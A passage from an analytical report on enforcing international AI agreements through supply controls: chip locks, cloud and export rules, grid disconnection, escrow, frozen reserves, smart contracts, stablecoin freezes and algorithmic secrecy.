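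Each side would then have to trust locks that the other side had made. Petrie suggests auditing the final designs, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips to compare their circuits with the plans. Petrie and colleagues want every party to be satisfied with how the supply chain is monitored. These are demanding conditions for two governments that guard their semiconductor industries for national security reasons. Inspectors would also have to make sure that no factory was making the same chips without the lock.

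## Cloud access and electricity: supplies that can be cut off

Someone who owns a chip can physically tamper with a lock built into it, but a company that rents the chip over the internet can't, because the chip stays in the cloud provider's building. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, point out that providers already meter each customer's use for billing and can, in principle, revoke access in real time. Whoever controls a data centre's power line can also stop its machines remotely, because the data centre can store only a little electricity.

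### What a closed account stops

A provider can cut off access at several levels. Closing a customer's account ends access to everything in it, including rented machines, stored files and email. Revoking a key, the long password that a customer's program sends with each request, stops only the programs that use that key. A provider can also close the interface to a model, which removes it for everybody. OpenAI scheduled such a shutdown of GPT-5 and several related models for 11 December 2026. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), programs that request these models afterwards will get an error, and fine-tuned versions will stop on the same day. Customers paid to have these versions trained further on their own examples but never held the resulting weights.

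A customer who loses his cloud account still has the code on his own computers, the data he has backed up elsewhere and any model weights he has downloaded. He can keep using these without the provider, but he loses access to files stored only with the provider.

He also keeps every answer the model has given him and can use those answers to train another model, which is called distillation. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had done this with OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). OpenAI could have stopped xAI from getting new answers by closing the interface, but it could not have taken back the old ones.

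### Four withdrawals

On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (JusticeInfo, *Life under sanctions*, 2026). Who closed the account is still disputed. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court (heise online, *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*). His statement is compatible with the loss of a single account, and Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* describes Microsoft as staying in touch with the court while "disconnecting" Khan. A Microsoft director later told a British parliamentary committee that the court had made the decision,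 but the company then asked the committee to change the record (Briefly, *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*).

The court has since replaced Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German product. On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the court as a whole. Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026) explains that American companies must stop dealing with the court after 180 days unless it addresses Washington's concerns, though licences still allow email, web hosting and video conferencing until April 2027. If those services stop when the licences end, the court will have had almost two years since the trouble with Khan's account to find other suppliers.

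Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds 49 per cent, had no such warning. The European Union imposed sanctions on it on 18 July 2025, and four days later Microsoft suspended its email and Teams accounts. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had shut it out of its own data despite its paid licences, and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, before the court ruled. In the meantime the refinery kept running, and the company set up email with an Indian provider.

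Microsoft openly acknowledged a third withdrawal. In September 2025 Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit within Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft had begun a review after *The Guardian* alleged that the unit was storing intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. *The Guardian* later reported that the unit appeared to have moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first article, weeks before the cut-off. If so, the unit kept the data even though Microsoft had disabled the services.

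On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced that on 12 November it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a programming tool that SpaceX had just bought, but it later abandoned the plan. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI explained that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service, and cited earlier breaches by Musk's companies. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership, and 12 November was the longest notice it allowed.

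The cut-off would have had little effect on Cursor. Its chief executive said that OpenAI's models served about 5 per cent of its users' traffic, and a co-founder of Anthropic promised to keep adding capacity for its competing model, Claude. Developers could still have used OpenAI's models with their own API keys or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

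Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that when the deadline came, OpenAI extended the access without naming a new one. On 2 December it announced a new agreement, which also brings its GPT-6 models to Grok Build, SpaceX's new name for Cursor. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) mentions stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs, but neither company has explained them in detail. The threat may have won OpenAI better terms, but it is just as possible that both companies wanted the revenue.

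In all four cases the provider was able to lock the customer out, but no customer seems to have been stopped for long from doing what it wanted. Email and programming assistants are easy to replace, but a developer who loses 20,000 rented chips in the middle of a training run may wait months for another provider with that many to spare. American regulators have tried to control this kind of rental.

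### Renting chips across a border

By the mid-2020s Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they could apparently rent them in a neighbouring country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of these chips while data centres there sold the computing power to China. An October 2023 rule forbade sending the chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether a rental counted. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

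BIS reversed this position in an interim final rule issued on 16 November 2026 and effective three days later. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips abroad if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from China, Macau and about twenty other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At their rated speed, that many chips could perform at most about 6 × 10^24 operations in ninety days, a twenty-seventh of what a cluster of 20,000 could do.

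The rule also covers chips that never move. If a data centre abroad starts renting installed chips to a restricted company above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to keep serving them. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also applies to remote access used to train or supply models for restricted companies, so a Chinese company can't get round it by asking a middleman to do the training.

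The rule sets out when a data centre operator must cut off a customer's access, but BIS cannot cut it off directly. If an operator in Malaysia ignores the rule, BIS can punish the company and deny it future chips, but the Chinese customer keeps its access. Nvidia, too, can only withhold future chips. It has indicated that it will not sell to anyone who rents more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

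BIS may not have the authority to impose the whole rule. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to cloud services, apparently because it thought the law had to change first. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore calls it notable that BIS has now acted without that change. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate has not. In early December it was still one of several chip bills before Congress, and The Standard reported that lawmakers hoped to attach such proposals to the annual defence bill. The Act could also settle how the law treats data centres inside the United States. A licence for an exported chip can set conditions on its later use, but a chip in Virginia has not been exported. Tang and Tran describe the legal questions about domestic data centres as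 more complex.

### Who is renting, and for what

A cloud provider can cut off a customer in seconds, but it first has to know which customer to cut off. Tang and Tran cite reports that users linked to China hid behind intermediaries in permissive countries. In response, the rule makes exporters ask who owns a data centre's customers. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, but a well-prepared shell company will be able to supply an answer.

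A customer can also divide a large job into small rentals. The rule adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres that share their workloads, which catches the simplest cases, but an operator who sees only his own part of the job may not know about the link. Experts whom Tang and Tran consulted estimated that if a job could run on about ten separate clusters, the threshold would have to be ten times lower to catch it. That would reduce the BIS figure to 75 H100s, or fewer than ten servers, which a university department might rent. Providers would then need to compare payment details, timing and patterns of use across accounts to find the few suspicious customers, and most of the people they monitored would be doing nothing wrong.

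Some of the experts replied that any sensible threshold would apply only to large, expensive clusters, because ordinary research uses orders of magnitude less computing power than training a leading model. They are probably right about jobs that need thousands of closely connected chips. Their argument is weaker for running a finished model, because separate copies can work in different places without exchanging much data.

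Even a well-enforced rule may just move demand elsewhere. If American cloud providers become harder to use, Tang and Tran expect customers to turn to foreign providers or look for their own chips, including smuggled ones. The regulator would then lose a control point in a provider's data centre, and more chips would be out of its reach.

### Disconnecting a data centre from the grid

Whoever owns the chips still has to power them. A large data centre usually gets its electricity from a high-voltage line through a substation with circuit breakers. The utility's control room can open these breakers remotely, which stops the current within a fraction of a second.

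Grid operators need to be able to cut customers off because supply and demand have to match from moment to moment. When demand exceeds generation, the frequency of the alternating current falls, and if it falls too far, power stations disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. The operator prevents this by ordering utilities to shed load, or cut off some customers to keep the rest supplied. During a winter storm in February 2021, the Texas operator, ERCOT, ordered cuts of up to 20,000 megawatts, and utilities had to black out whole neighbourhoods. The state later counted 246 deaths from the storm, most of them from cold.

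Texas has since made it easier to cut off data centres before homes. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, applies to customers with a demand of 75 megawatts or more. Except for certain critical customers, those that connect after the end of 2025 must have equipment that lets their load be cut remotely when the grid operator orders emergency cuts. In an emergency, the operator can also tell large sites with backup generators to switch to them or reduce their demand.

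This is a working lock on very large loads, but it closes only when electricity is short. The law gives nobody the power to disconnect a data centre for training a forbidden model. It also doesn't require the computers to stop, because a site that switches to its own generators has done what the operator asked. To use the same breakers to enforce an AI agreement, lawmakers would have to write a different condition and deal with the generators.

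### From one server to a hundred thousand chips

An H100 server with eight chips draws about 10 kilowatts at full load; Nvidia gives a maximum of 10.2 for its own model. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs 12,500 such servers, so its demand before cooling is

12,500 × 10.2 kW ≈ 130 MW.

The table applies the same figure to the thresholds of the two American rules. The last column assumes a diesel generator that burns 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, which is typical for large ones.

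| Installation | H100 chips | Power before cooling | Diesel per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 8 | 10 kW | 65 litres |
| BIS threshold for remote access | about 750 | 1 MW | 6,200 litres |
| Texas threshold for remote disconnection | about 59,000 | 75 MW | 490,000 litres |
| Large training cluster | 100,000 | 130 MW | 840,000 litres |

One server needs about as much power as a fast home charger for an electric car. A utility can't pick it out from the other loads in the street, and could stop it only by cutting off the whole building. The large cluster needs its own connection to the transmission network, so the utility knows exactly where it is and can disconnect it alone. Seven hundred and fifty chips fall in between. They use as much power as a small factory, and the Texas law would not apply to them until there were almost eighty times as many. (Cooling adds to the demand, so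 a real site would reach the 75 megawatts with fewer chips than the table suggests.)

Control over electricity therefore limits how much computing can be done in one place more than how much can be done in total. An owner can get around this limit by spreading the chips over many buildings, but the connections between them will be slower. Slower connections are a serious problem for training a large model but a minor one for running many copies of a finished model.

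### Generators and stored fuel

Data centres are unusually well prepared for a power cut. Batteries carry the load for a few minutes while diesel generators start, and many sites keep enough fuel for a day or two. After that they depend on deliveries. The large cluster in the table would burn about 35,000 litres an hour, roughly a road tanker's load, while the single server would burn less than three. An authority that could cut off the grid supply could presumably also stop the tankers.

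On-site gas turbines are a longer-lasting alternative to the grid. xAI installed them at its Memphis data centre because it wanted more power than the local utility could provide at first. With turbines, an owner can do without the grid operator, but the gas arrives through a pipeline, which can be shut off at a valve. Only an owner with a private gas field, a dam or a reactor that runs for a year or more between refuellings can do without outside suppliers for long.

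### Solar inverters and Russian gas

Equipment that produces electricity can also be locked remotely. In November 2024, solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and elsewhere. An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that a house uses. Reuters connected the shutdown with a commercial dispute between Deye and Sol-Ark, which sells Deye's inverters under its own brand in America, but could not determine how many devices were affected. The shutdown may have helped to keep unauthorised imports out of Sol-Ark's market, but it disabled equipment that householders had already paid for. An owner who had kept the inverter offline might well have escaped the lock, as with a car that stops only on the lender's signal, whereas a breaker at a substation can cut off a customer's supply without relying on the customer's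 equipment.

In Russia's gas cut-offs of 2022, the supplier and the customers were all states, or close to it. On 27 April the state-controlled company Gazprom stopped deliveries to Poland and Bulgaria, which had refused to pay under a new rouble payment scheme. Over the summer it reduced the flow through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline to Germany, to 40 per cent of capacity and then to 20 per cent, and at the end of August it stopped the flow entirely. Gazprom blamed faulty turbines, which European governments called a pretext.

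The cut-offs did a great deal of damage. The European wholesale price of gas rose above €300 per megawatt-hour in August 2022, more than ten times its level in early 2021, and some factories closed because they could not afford it. Gazprom's payment scheme partly succeeded, since several large European buyers accepted it and kept their gas for a time. But if the aim was to make Europe give up its support for Ukraine, the cut-offs failed. Governments filled their gas stores before the winter, bought liquefied gas from elsewhere and persuaded people to use less, and Germany opened its first import terminal for liquefied gas that December. Russia's share of the European Union's gas imports fell from about 45 per cent in 2021 to about 15 per cent in 2023. Gazprom lost its leverage by cutting off the gas, because its customers then built alternatives they had not thought worth the money before.

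Stored gas got Europe through the months it needed to find substitutes. Computing power cannot be stored, so a cloud customer who suddenly loses access has to stop work at once. In the longer term, though, customers may well look for substitutes, as Europe did. Tang and Tran warn that each additional condition on American chips and clouds gives China another reason to rely on its own.

### Neighbours on the same supply, and the hand on the switch

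Cutting off a supply affects everyone who depends on it. Millions of European households were harmed by a dispute between Moscow and their governments, and Nayara's employees lost their email because of who owned the company's shares. The operator can limit the harm if the target has its own account or substation, but not if a dangerous project rents a tenth of a data centre that also serves hospitals and the operator doesn't know which tenth. A project that fears disconnection therefore has good reason to share its supply with as many innocent people as possible.

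Supply locks have a more basic weakness between states. China's data centres run on China's grid, and Chinese companies own many of the clouds, so the government that might break an agreement also controls the supplies that would have to be cut off to enforce it. The United States can cut off Chinese AI developers only where they rent American chips abroad, and they can stop renting them.

Electricity could still help two governments that wanted to restrain each other. They could agree to keep large clusters at declared sites without their own generators, and let foreign inspectors read the meters. The inspectors would notice if a shut-down site started up again, because a 130-megawatt load is hard to hide at a single substation. They could report it within the hour, but the host government would still control the power supply.

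## Money: escrow, freezing and programmed payment

A government that controls its own power supply may still keep much of its savings abroad, in accounts that others maintain. Most modern money is an entry in a ledger. A customer with £1,000 in a bank account has a bank that owes her £1,000 and has recorded the debt. When she pays a shop, her bank reduces her balance and the shop's bank increases the shop's. If her bank refuses to make the payment, it still owes her the money but she cannot spend it, and copying her bank statement would not help.

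States are in the same position with their foreign reserves. A central bank usually holds these as deposits and other governments' bonds, which are recorded by foreign banks and depositaries (companies that keep track of who owns which securities). Unlike the owner of a locked chip, the owner of a blocked account has no physical device to tamper with.

### Escrow between Iran and the United States

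In November 1979, after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage, the United States froze Iranian state assets. Algeria mediated a settlement, the Algiers Accords of 19 January 1981. Neither side wanted to act first, so the United States moved about $8 billion of Iran's money into escrow accounts that Iran had accepted. The next day Algeria certified that the 52 hostages had left Iran. This certification released the money, partly to Iran and partly to banks that had lent to it.

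A second escrow dealt with American companies and citizens who had claims against Iran. The United States agreed to end their lawsuits in its own courts, and a new tribunal in The Hague would hear the claims instead. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) describes how Iranian money was to pay for any awards:

1. In August 1981 the United States transferred a further $2.038 billion of Iranian assets to a Dutch bank, the N.V. Settlement Bank.
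2. The Dutch bank put $1 billion of this into a Security Account and sent the rest to Iran.
3. It kept the account on its own books in the name of Algeria's central bank, the escrow agent. According to the treaty text in Officiële Bekendmakingen (1981), the Dutch government's official publications, the account's sole purpose was to secure and pay the tribunal's awards.
4. When the tribunal made an award against Iran, the money came out of the account.
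5. If the balance fell below $500 million, the bank notified Iran, which had to refill the account promptly.
6. Once the tribunal's president certifies that Iran has satisfied every award, whatever remains goes back to Iran.

Only the fifth step required Iran to act. Iran refilled the account for many years, and the tribunal let it use the interest on the deposit to do so. On 5 November 1992, after several large awards, the balance fell to $253,628,936.74. The bank sent a telex to Iran's central bank, but this time Iran did not refill the account.

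Iran argued that the two private claims still open were worth at most $62 million before interest, so the account already held several times the amount it might have to pay out. The United States replied that the account was also meant to keep Iran cooperating until the last award, and that an American counterclaim raised the total above $500 million. In December 2000 the tribunal found that Iran had been in breach for eight years. It did not order Iran to refill the account, because it expected Iran to comply.

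Iran still did not pay. In the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004), the judges requested that Iran comply, which is how they usually phrase an order, and acknowledged that they had no power to enforce their decisions. The United States had asked to pay any awards it owed Iran into the account until the balance was back at $500 million, and for the tribunal to suspend Iran's own claims in the meantime. The tribunal refused both measures, which would have put some pressure on Iran.

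Iran's breach apparently cost no claimant anything, because the account already held money to pay awards. By the time of the 2003 hearing, Iran could argue that it had paid every award to American nationals. But its promise to add more money was backed only by its word. An escrow secures claims only up to the amount it holds, so a designer who wants more security has to collect more at the start. The negotiators in Algiers could do that because the United States had already frozen the money. Iran had to accept these terms to get the rest back, and it complained that the United States had put up no comparable security for awards against itself.

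The tribunal still exists, and Iran has reportedly registered a new claim there over American military operations since early 2025 (Doughty Street Chambers, *Case A-34*).

### Russia's immobilised reserves

Unlike Iran, which had signed the terms on which the Dutch bank held its money, Russia never agreed to the terms on which the European Union holds its reserves. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about €260 billion of Russian state assets, according to Topky's *Moskva priznáva obrovské odškodné*. Most of them are at Euroclear, a depositary in Brussels. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026) gives Euroclear's latest figure as €204 billion.

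At first all 27 member states had to renew the freeze every six months, so a single government could have ended it. On 12 December 2025 the Council, which represents those governments, moved the freeze to Article 122 of one of the EU's founding treaties, which requires only a qualified majority (SIEPS, 2025). *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) prohibits any direct or indirect transfer of the Russian central bank's assets or reserves. Russia still owns its claim on Euroclear but can't collect it.

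The regulation has no fixed end date. The Council considers it appropriate to lift the ban once Russia has stopped the war, has provided enough reparations for Ukraine to rebuild without cost to the EU, and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy. No machine could check conditions like these, so the member states, which are not neutral in the matter, will have to decide whether Russia has met them.

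Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the Council chose the wrong legal basis, because a provision about economic difficulties cannot support a measure that is still foreign policy. Russia's central bank is challenging the regulation at the EU's General Court in case T-150/26 (Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026)). The case was still pending in October 2026, when the court allowed twelve member states and the European Commission to take part (RAPSI's *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026)).

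Russia has also sued in its own courts. In May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay the central bank 18.2 trillion roubles, roughly the value of the frozen assets, and Euroclear lost its appeals there. The EU has since allowed its own courts to ignore such judgments, but Russia could try to seize Euroclear's property in China, the United Arab Emirates or Kazakhstan, according to Ekonomichna Pravda's *Центробанк РФ подав позов до вищого суду ЄС*. In the first nine months of 2026 Russia's countermeasures and the sanctions cost Euroclear €233 million directly, most of it set aside for claims in Russian courts.

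The frozen assets earn money for Ukraine. When a Russian-owned bond matures, its issuer repays Euroclear, which invests the cash because it can't pass it on. Interfax's *Доходы Euroclear от замороженных активов РФ за девять месяцев сократились на 6%* lists the interest for each year since 2022, a total of about €20.7 billion by the end of September 2026. Euroclear has transferred about €8 billion of its earnings to the EU for Ukraine. The Council says the cash that has built up can be kept because it does not belong to Russia's central bank.

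Governments disagree about whether to go further and use the assets themselves. Four EU countries renewed their push to use the assets, worth €210 billion (Euronews' *Four EU countries renew push to use Russian assets to support Ukraine*, 2026), and within a week Belgium was resisting (Euronews' *Belgium pushes back against new attempt to use Russian assets*, 2026). The EU has reserved the right to use the assets to recover a €90 billion loan that Ukraine has to repay only if Russia pays reparations (Mediafax's *Rusia amenință UE cu acțiuni în instanță*). But at the end of October officials told the Kyiv Independent that using the assets was the least desired way to finance Ukraine. A month later EU leaders failed to agree on another loan, of €45 billion, and the assets were still in dispute (The Straits Times' *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall*, 2026).

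### What the freeze stopped

The freeze stopped Russia from spending the money but did not stop the war, which was in its fifth year in late 2026. The Kyiv Independent's *'Solidarity' and winter top EU agenda* quotes European leaders who saw little chance of peace before the spring. According to the Council's own regulation, Russia's economy grew strongly after 2022, largely because of military spending, and slowed markedly only in 2025.

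The freeze may still have been useful. The Council expects that Russia would spend any money it got back directly on the war. It needed to make some such claim to justify an economic emergency measure, but a government short of funds in wartime seems to have little reason to do otherwise. Nobody knows how much more Russia could have done with another €204 billion.

Russia's frozen reserves have a different weakness as a bond. A bond works only if its owner expects to get it back by keeping the promise. In early 2025 the World Bank and its partners estimated the cost of rebuilding Ukraine at $524 billion. If Russia had to pay even half of that to unlock about $228 billion at Euroclear, it would lose money by complying. The reserves can still fund compensation, but they give Russia little incentive to end the war, and talk of confiscation weakens that incentive further.

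Frozen money can remain a bargaining chip for decades. In 2026, forty-five years after the Algiers Accords, a dispute over frozen Iranian assets was again holding up an agreement between the United States and Iran, according to Shafaq News' *$24 billion frozen asset dispute blocks final US-Iran agreement*.

### A contract that holds the money

The Council changed the rule for ending its freeze almost four years after imposing it. A government asked to post a bond abroad will have noticed this and may prefer a keeper that no other government can pressure. A smart contract seems to be such a keeper.

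The program runs on a blockchain, a ledger of which thousands of computers keep matching copies. An ordinary account on it has a private key, and whoever knows the key can sign payments. On the Ethereum blockchain, a program can have an account too. Nobody has a private key to that account, so its money moves only when the program's code moves it. Two rivals could use such a program as an escrow:

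1. They agree on the code and publish it on the blockchain, where both can read it.
2. Each sends its bond to the program's account.
3. The program waits for either a signed report of a breach or an agreed final date.
4. If a valid report arrives, the program pays the offender's bond to the other side. If the date passes without one, it returns both bonds.

Every computer in the network runs the same code on the same entries and gets the same result. The fourth step is a programmed sanction, and neither rival can stop it by calling its bank.

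### The oracle problem

The program can check a date, a balance or a signature because these are on the blockchain, but it can't detect whether a laboratory in another country has trained a forbidden model. A person or a sensor has to report that, and programmers call such a source an oracle. The program is only as reliable as the oracle's report, which is known as the oracle problem. The Algiers escrow also depended on an outside report, which Algeria provided by certifying that the hostages had left.

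The electricity meter at the inspected data centre in the previous section could sign each reading with its own key and send it to the contract, which would confiscate the bond if the load rose above an agreed limit. The signature proves that the reading came from that meter, but not that all the electricity passes through it. An owner could run a second cable around the meter and continue the forbidden project without losing the bond, so someone has to inspect the cables.

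A panel of human reporters can look at more of the evidence, but its members can be bribed. Suppose that an odd number n of reporters decide by majority, that each has deposited a sum s which it loses for a false report, and that they care only about money. A party that wants to save its bond B has to compensate (n + 1)/2 of them, so a bribe pays whenever

B > s(n + 1)/2.

If 21 reporters have each deposited $50 million, a majority of 11 has $550 million at stake. That would protect a bond of $500 million but not one of $10 billion. Honest reporters would cost more than this to bribe, or would refuse altogether. But a reporter loses his deposit only if another oracle establishes that he lied.

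The voting rule also affects how many reporters each side would have to bribe. If all 21 must agree before the program forfeits a bond, the accused can block forfeiture by bribing one of them, while the accuser can't win by bribing a few. If any single reporter can trigger forfeiture, the accuser needs to bribe only one. Majority voting avoids both extremes, but two rivals would still need to find a deciding voter they both trust, as they would with a divided licence key.

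Some promises can be enforced without an oracle. If a borrower promises to repay a loan on the same blockchain, the program can check whether the payment has arrived. Most promises between states concern events outside the blockchain, so they do need an oracle.

### The DAO and the rewritten ledger

A program can also fail on its own ledger. In 2016 investors put nearly $200 million into The DAO, a crowdfunding scheme on Ethereum whose members were to vote on how to use their pooled money. Sirer (2026), in *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again*, recalls that he and two colleagues published a warning about the scheme roughly three weeks before someone robbed it.

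Sirer compares the flaw to a cash machine that checks a customer's balance, pays out the notes and only then deducts the amount. The thief found a way to request withdrawals repeatedly before the deduction, while the balance was still full. He took about $60 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. He ended up with 5 per cent of all ether, and another 10 per cent was at risk.

The code had allowed the attacker to take the ether, and no one had a key that could reverse the transfer. But the stolen ether had gone into an offshoot of The DAO with its own waiting period, which gave Ethereum's developers and users time to argue. On 20 July 2016 most of them switched to new software that moved the ether to a place where investors could reclaim it. Those who objected kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, in which the theft was never reversed. Ethereum Classic is now worth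 far less than 1 per cent as much as Ethereum.

A blockchain therefore does have keyholders, namely the people who choose which software to run and which version of the ledger to accept as money. They are numerous and hard to organise, and have rarely used this power. But they did use it when a large enough sum was at stake, and a bond between great powers might be larger. A state that had lost such a bond could ask them to use it again, and could pressure developers within its reach.

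On some networks a small group can intervene much faster. After thieves robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, the security council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, moved stolen assets without the thieves' private key. This comes from Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026), an AI-written news report. Such a council can repair a disaster like The DAO within days, but its power to move assets also means that an escrow on its network is only as independent as the council's members.

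### Tokens that an issuer can freeze

Ether's value fluctuates, which makes it awkward to use as a bond. Many users prefer stablecoins, which are tokens that an issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. The two best-known issuers are Tether, which issues USDT, and Circle, which issues USDC.

A stablecoin is a smart contract that contains a table of balances and a list of blocked addresses. Before each transfer, the contract checks the list, and if the sender is on it, the transfer fails. The holder still has his private key, but the contract no longer carries out the transfers he signs. Only the issuer can add an address to the list. On 9 November 2026, Tether blocked five addresses holding about 24.35 million USDT, and all five entries appeared in the same ledger update, according to EconoTimes' *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35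 Million USDT* (2026).

The Binance theft, which the FBI attributes to North Korea, was the largest test of this power so far. The thieves took $6.43 billion on 29 October. Tether says it froze more than $1.5 billion within 30 minutes (The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026)). *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) puts the two issuers' total at about $2.4 billion, which would make Circle's share somewhat under $900 million. According to an estimate that Basis Desk attributes to the analytics firm Elliptic, about 44 per cent of the stolen assets were frozen a week after the theft, including those that Arbitrum's council moved, which left $3.6 billion unfrozen.

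Tether says it has now frozen more than 7 billion USDT in total. It has also returned about 1.2 billion to victims and law enforcement by issuing new tokens to replace the stolen ones. A bank could do the same only if the thief's bank cooperated. Freezing can also affect the wrong person. Daodu notes that not all the wallets frozen after the Binance theft belonged to the thieves, and warns that an innocent person's wallet could be blocked because stolen tokens passed through it.

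Tether uses the same list against states. The company follows the US Treasury's sanctions list and says it has frozen nearly $550 million linked to Iran in 2026, including $344 million at two addresses that the Treasury identified the next day as belonging to Iran's central bank. Venezuela's state oil company was reportedly taking as much as 80 per cent of its oil revenue in USDT to get round American sanctions, which made it dependent on Tether's ledger instead of the banks'. CoinGeek's *Did Tether freeze Venezuela’s stablecoins?* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Tether was helping American authorities to freeze dozens of wallets involved in this trade.

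If two hostile states put USDT in escrow in a smart contract, the code determines when the money is paid out, but Tether can block the contract's account or the recipient's at any time. This undoes much of the point of using a smart contract. The states could use ether instead, but their deposits might lose half their value in a bad year.

### Money that nobody else keeps

No ledger records who owns a banknote, so whoever holds it can spend it without a bank's approval. In January 2016 the United States settled one of Iran's old claims before the Hague tribunal and flew the first $400 million to Tehran in European banknotes, because sanctions had cut Iran off from ordinary bank transfers. But large sums of cash are hard to move, since a billion dollars in $100 notes weighs ten tonnes.

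The issuer of a banknote can still cancel it. In November 2016 India withdrew its two highest-value notes, which made up about 86 per cent of its cash by value, and gave people several weeks to take them to a bank. The government hoped that criminals would not dare to hand theirs in. More than 99 per cent of the notes came back, and people who had done nothing wrong went through months of hardship.

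Gold has no issuer that can freeze it, so its safety depends on where it is stored. In 2022 Russia kept its gold, about a fifth of its reserves, in vaults at home, where Euroclear and the EU could not freeze it. Venezuela had left some of its gold in London, and the Bank of England declined to hand it over. A state that wants to spend gold stored at home still has to find a buyer who isn't afraid of sanctions, and that buyer will probably ask for a discount.

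Bitcoin and ether have no issuer either. If owners keep their own private keys, no company can block the coins, although exchanges can refuse to change them into ordinary money. This is presumably part of why more than half of the Binance loot got away. Such coins are therefore hard to freeze after a breach, and they can serve as a bond only if their owner hands them over beforehand.

Moving reserves into another currency gives a different government the power to freeze them, and that government may or may not be friendlier. Before invading Ukraine, Russia had shifted part of its reserves into Chinese yuan, which the West could not freeze. But the largest share of Iran's blocked funds, roughly $20 billion, is in China, according to Shafaq News.

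The greatest limit on a financial lock is that a state controls the ledger of its own currency. Russia pays its soldiers and most of its arms factories in roubles, and its central bank can create as many roubles as the government needs. People accept them because shops take them and taxes are due in them. Creating more roubles causes inflation, which together with high interest rates had begun to slow the Russian economy by 2025. Russia can't use roubles to buy machine tools from a foreign seller who wants dollars, so a freeze matters most for projects that depend on imports.

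A company can't tax anyone, so a bank that freezes its accounts can stop it from paying its staff. A government whose foreign savings are frozen can still tax, print money and, if necessary, take what it needs by force. If a state posts a bond to back a promise, the bond therefore has to be something the state can't replace by printing, and another party has to hold it before the promise is broken. The amount has to depend on the promise.

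## Algorithms and expertise: knowledge that needs no further supply

A government that loses its foreign savings still has everything its scientists know. In 2017 researchers at Google described the transformer in a paper that anyone can download. Google also patented the design, so it can sue other companies for using it, but the patent doesn't physically prevent anyone from running the design on a computer.

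The transformer fails all six tests of a lockable resource, for much the same reasons a recipe does. Any programmer can copy the paper and the code, and after that she doesn't need Google or another supplier. Nobody could withdraw the method now, even if every government wanted to. A machine could detect it only by examining what her chips are running, and it would find much the same design in most other language models.

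AI companies also have much unpublished knowledge. They keep some of it as trade secrets, such as training code and notes on failed experiments. The rest is the tacit skill of their engineers.

### Trade secrets

Keeping a method secret can slow down a rival who is behind. But secrecy can't enforce the owner's promise not to use a method it already knows, because the owner alone controls access to it.

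If the leading AI developers stopped publishing and leaking their methods, outsiders may be delayed only briefly. They would have to rely on the open-source community, which is perhaps several months behind, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). Scher adds that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure. An engineer can carry one to her next job without taking any files. Her old employer can sue if it finds out, but courts in California, where several of the largest developers have their offices, won't enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor.

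### Skill that nobody wrote down

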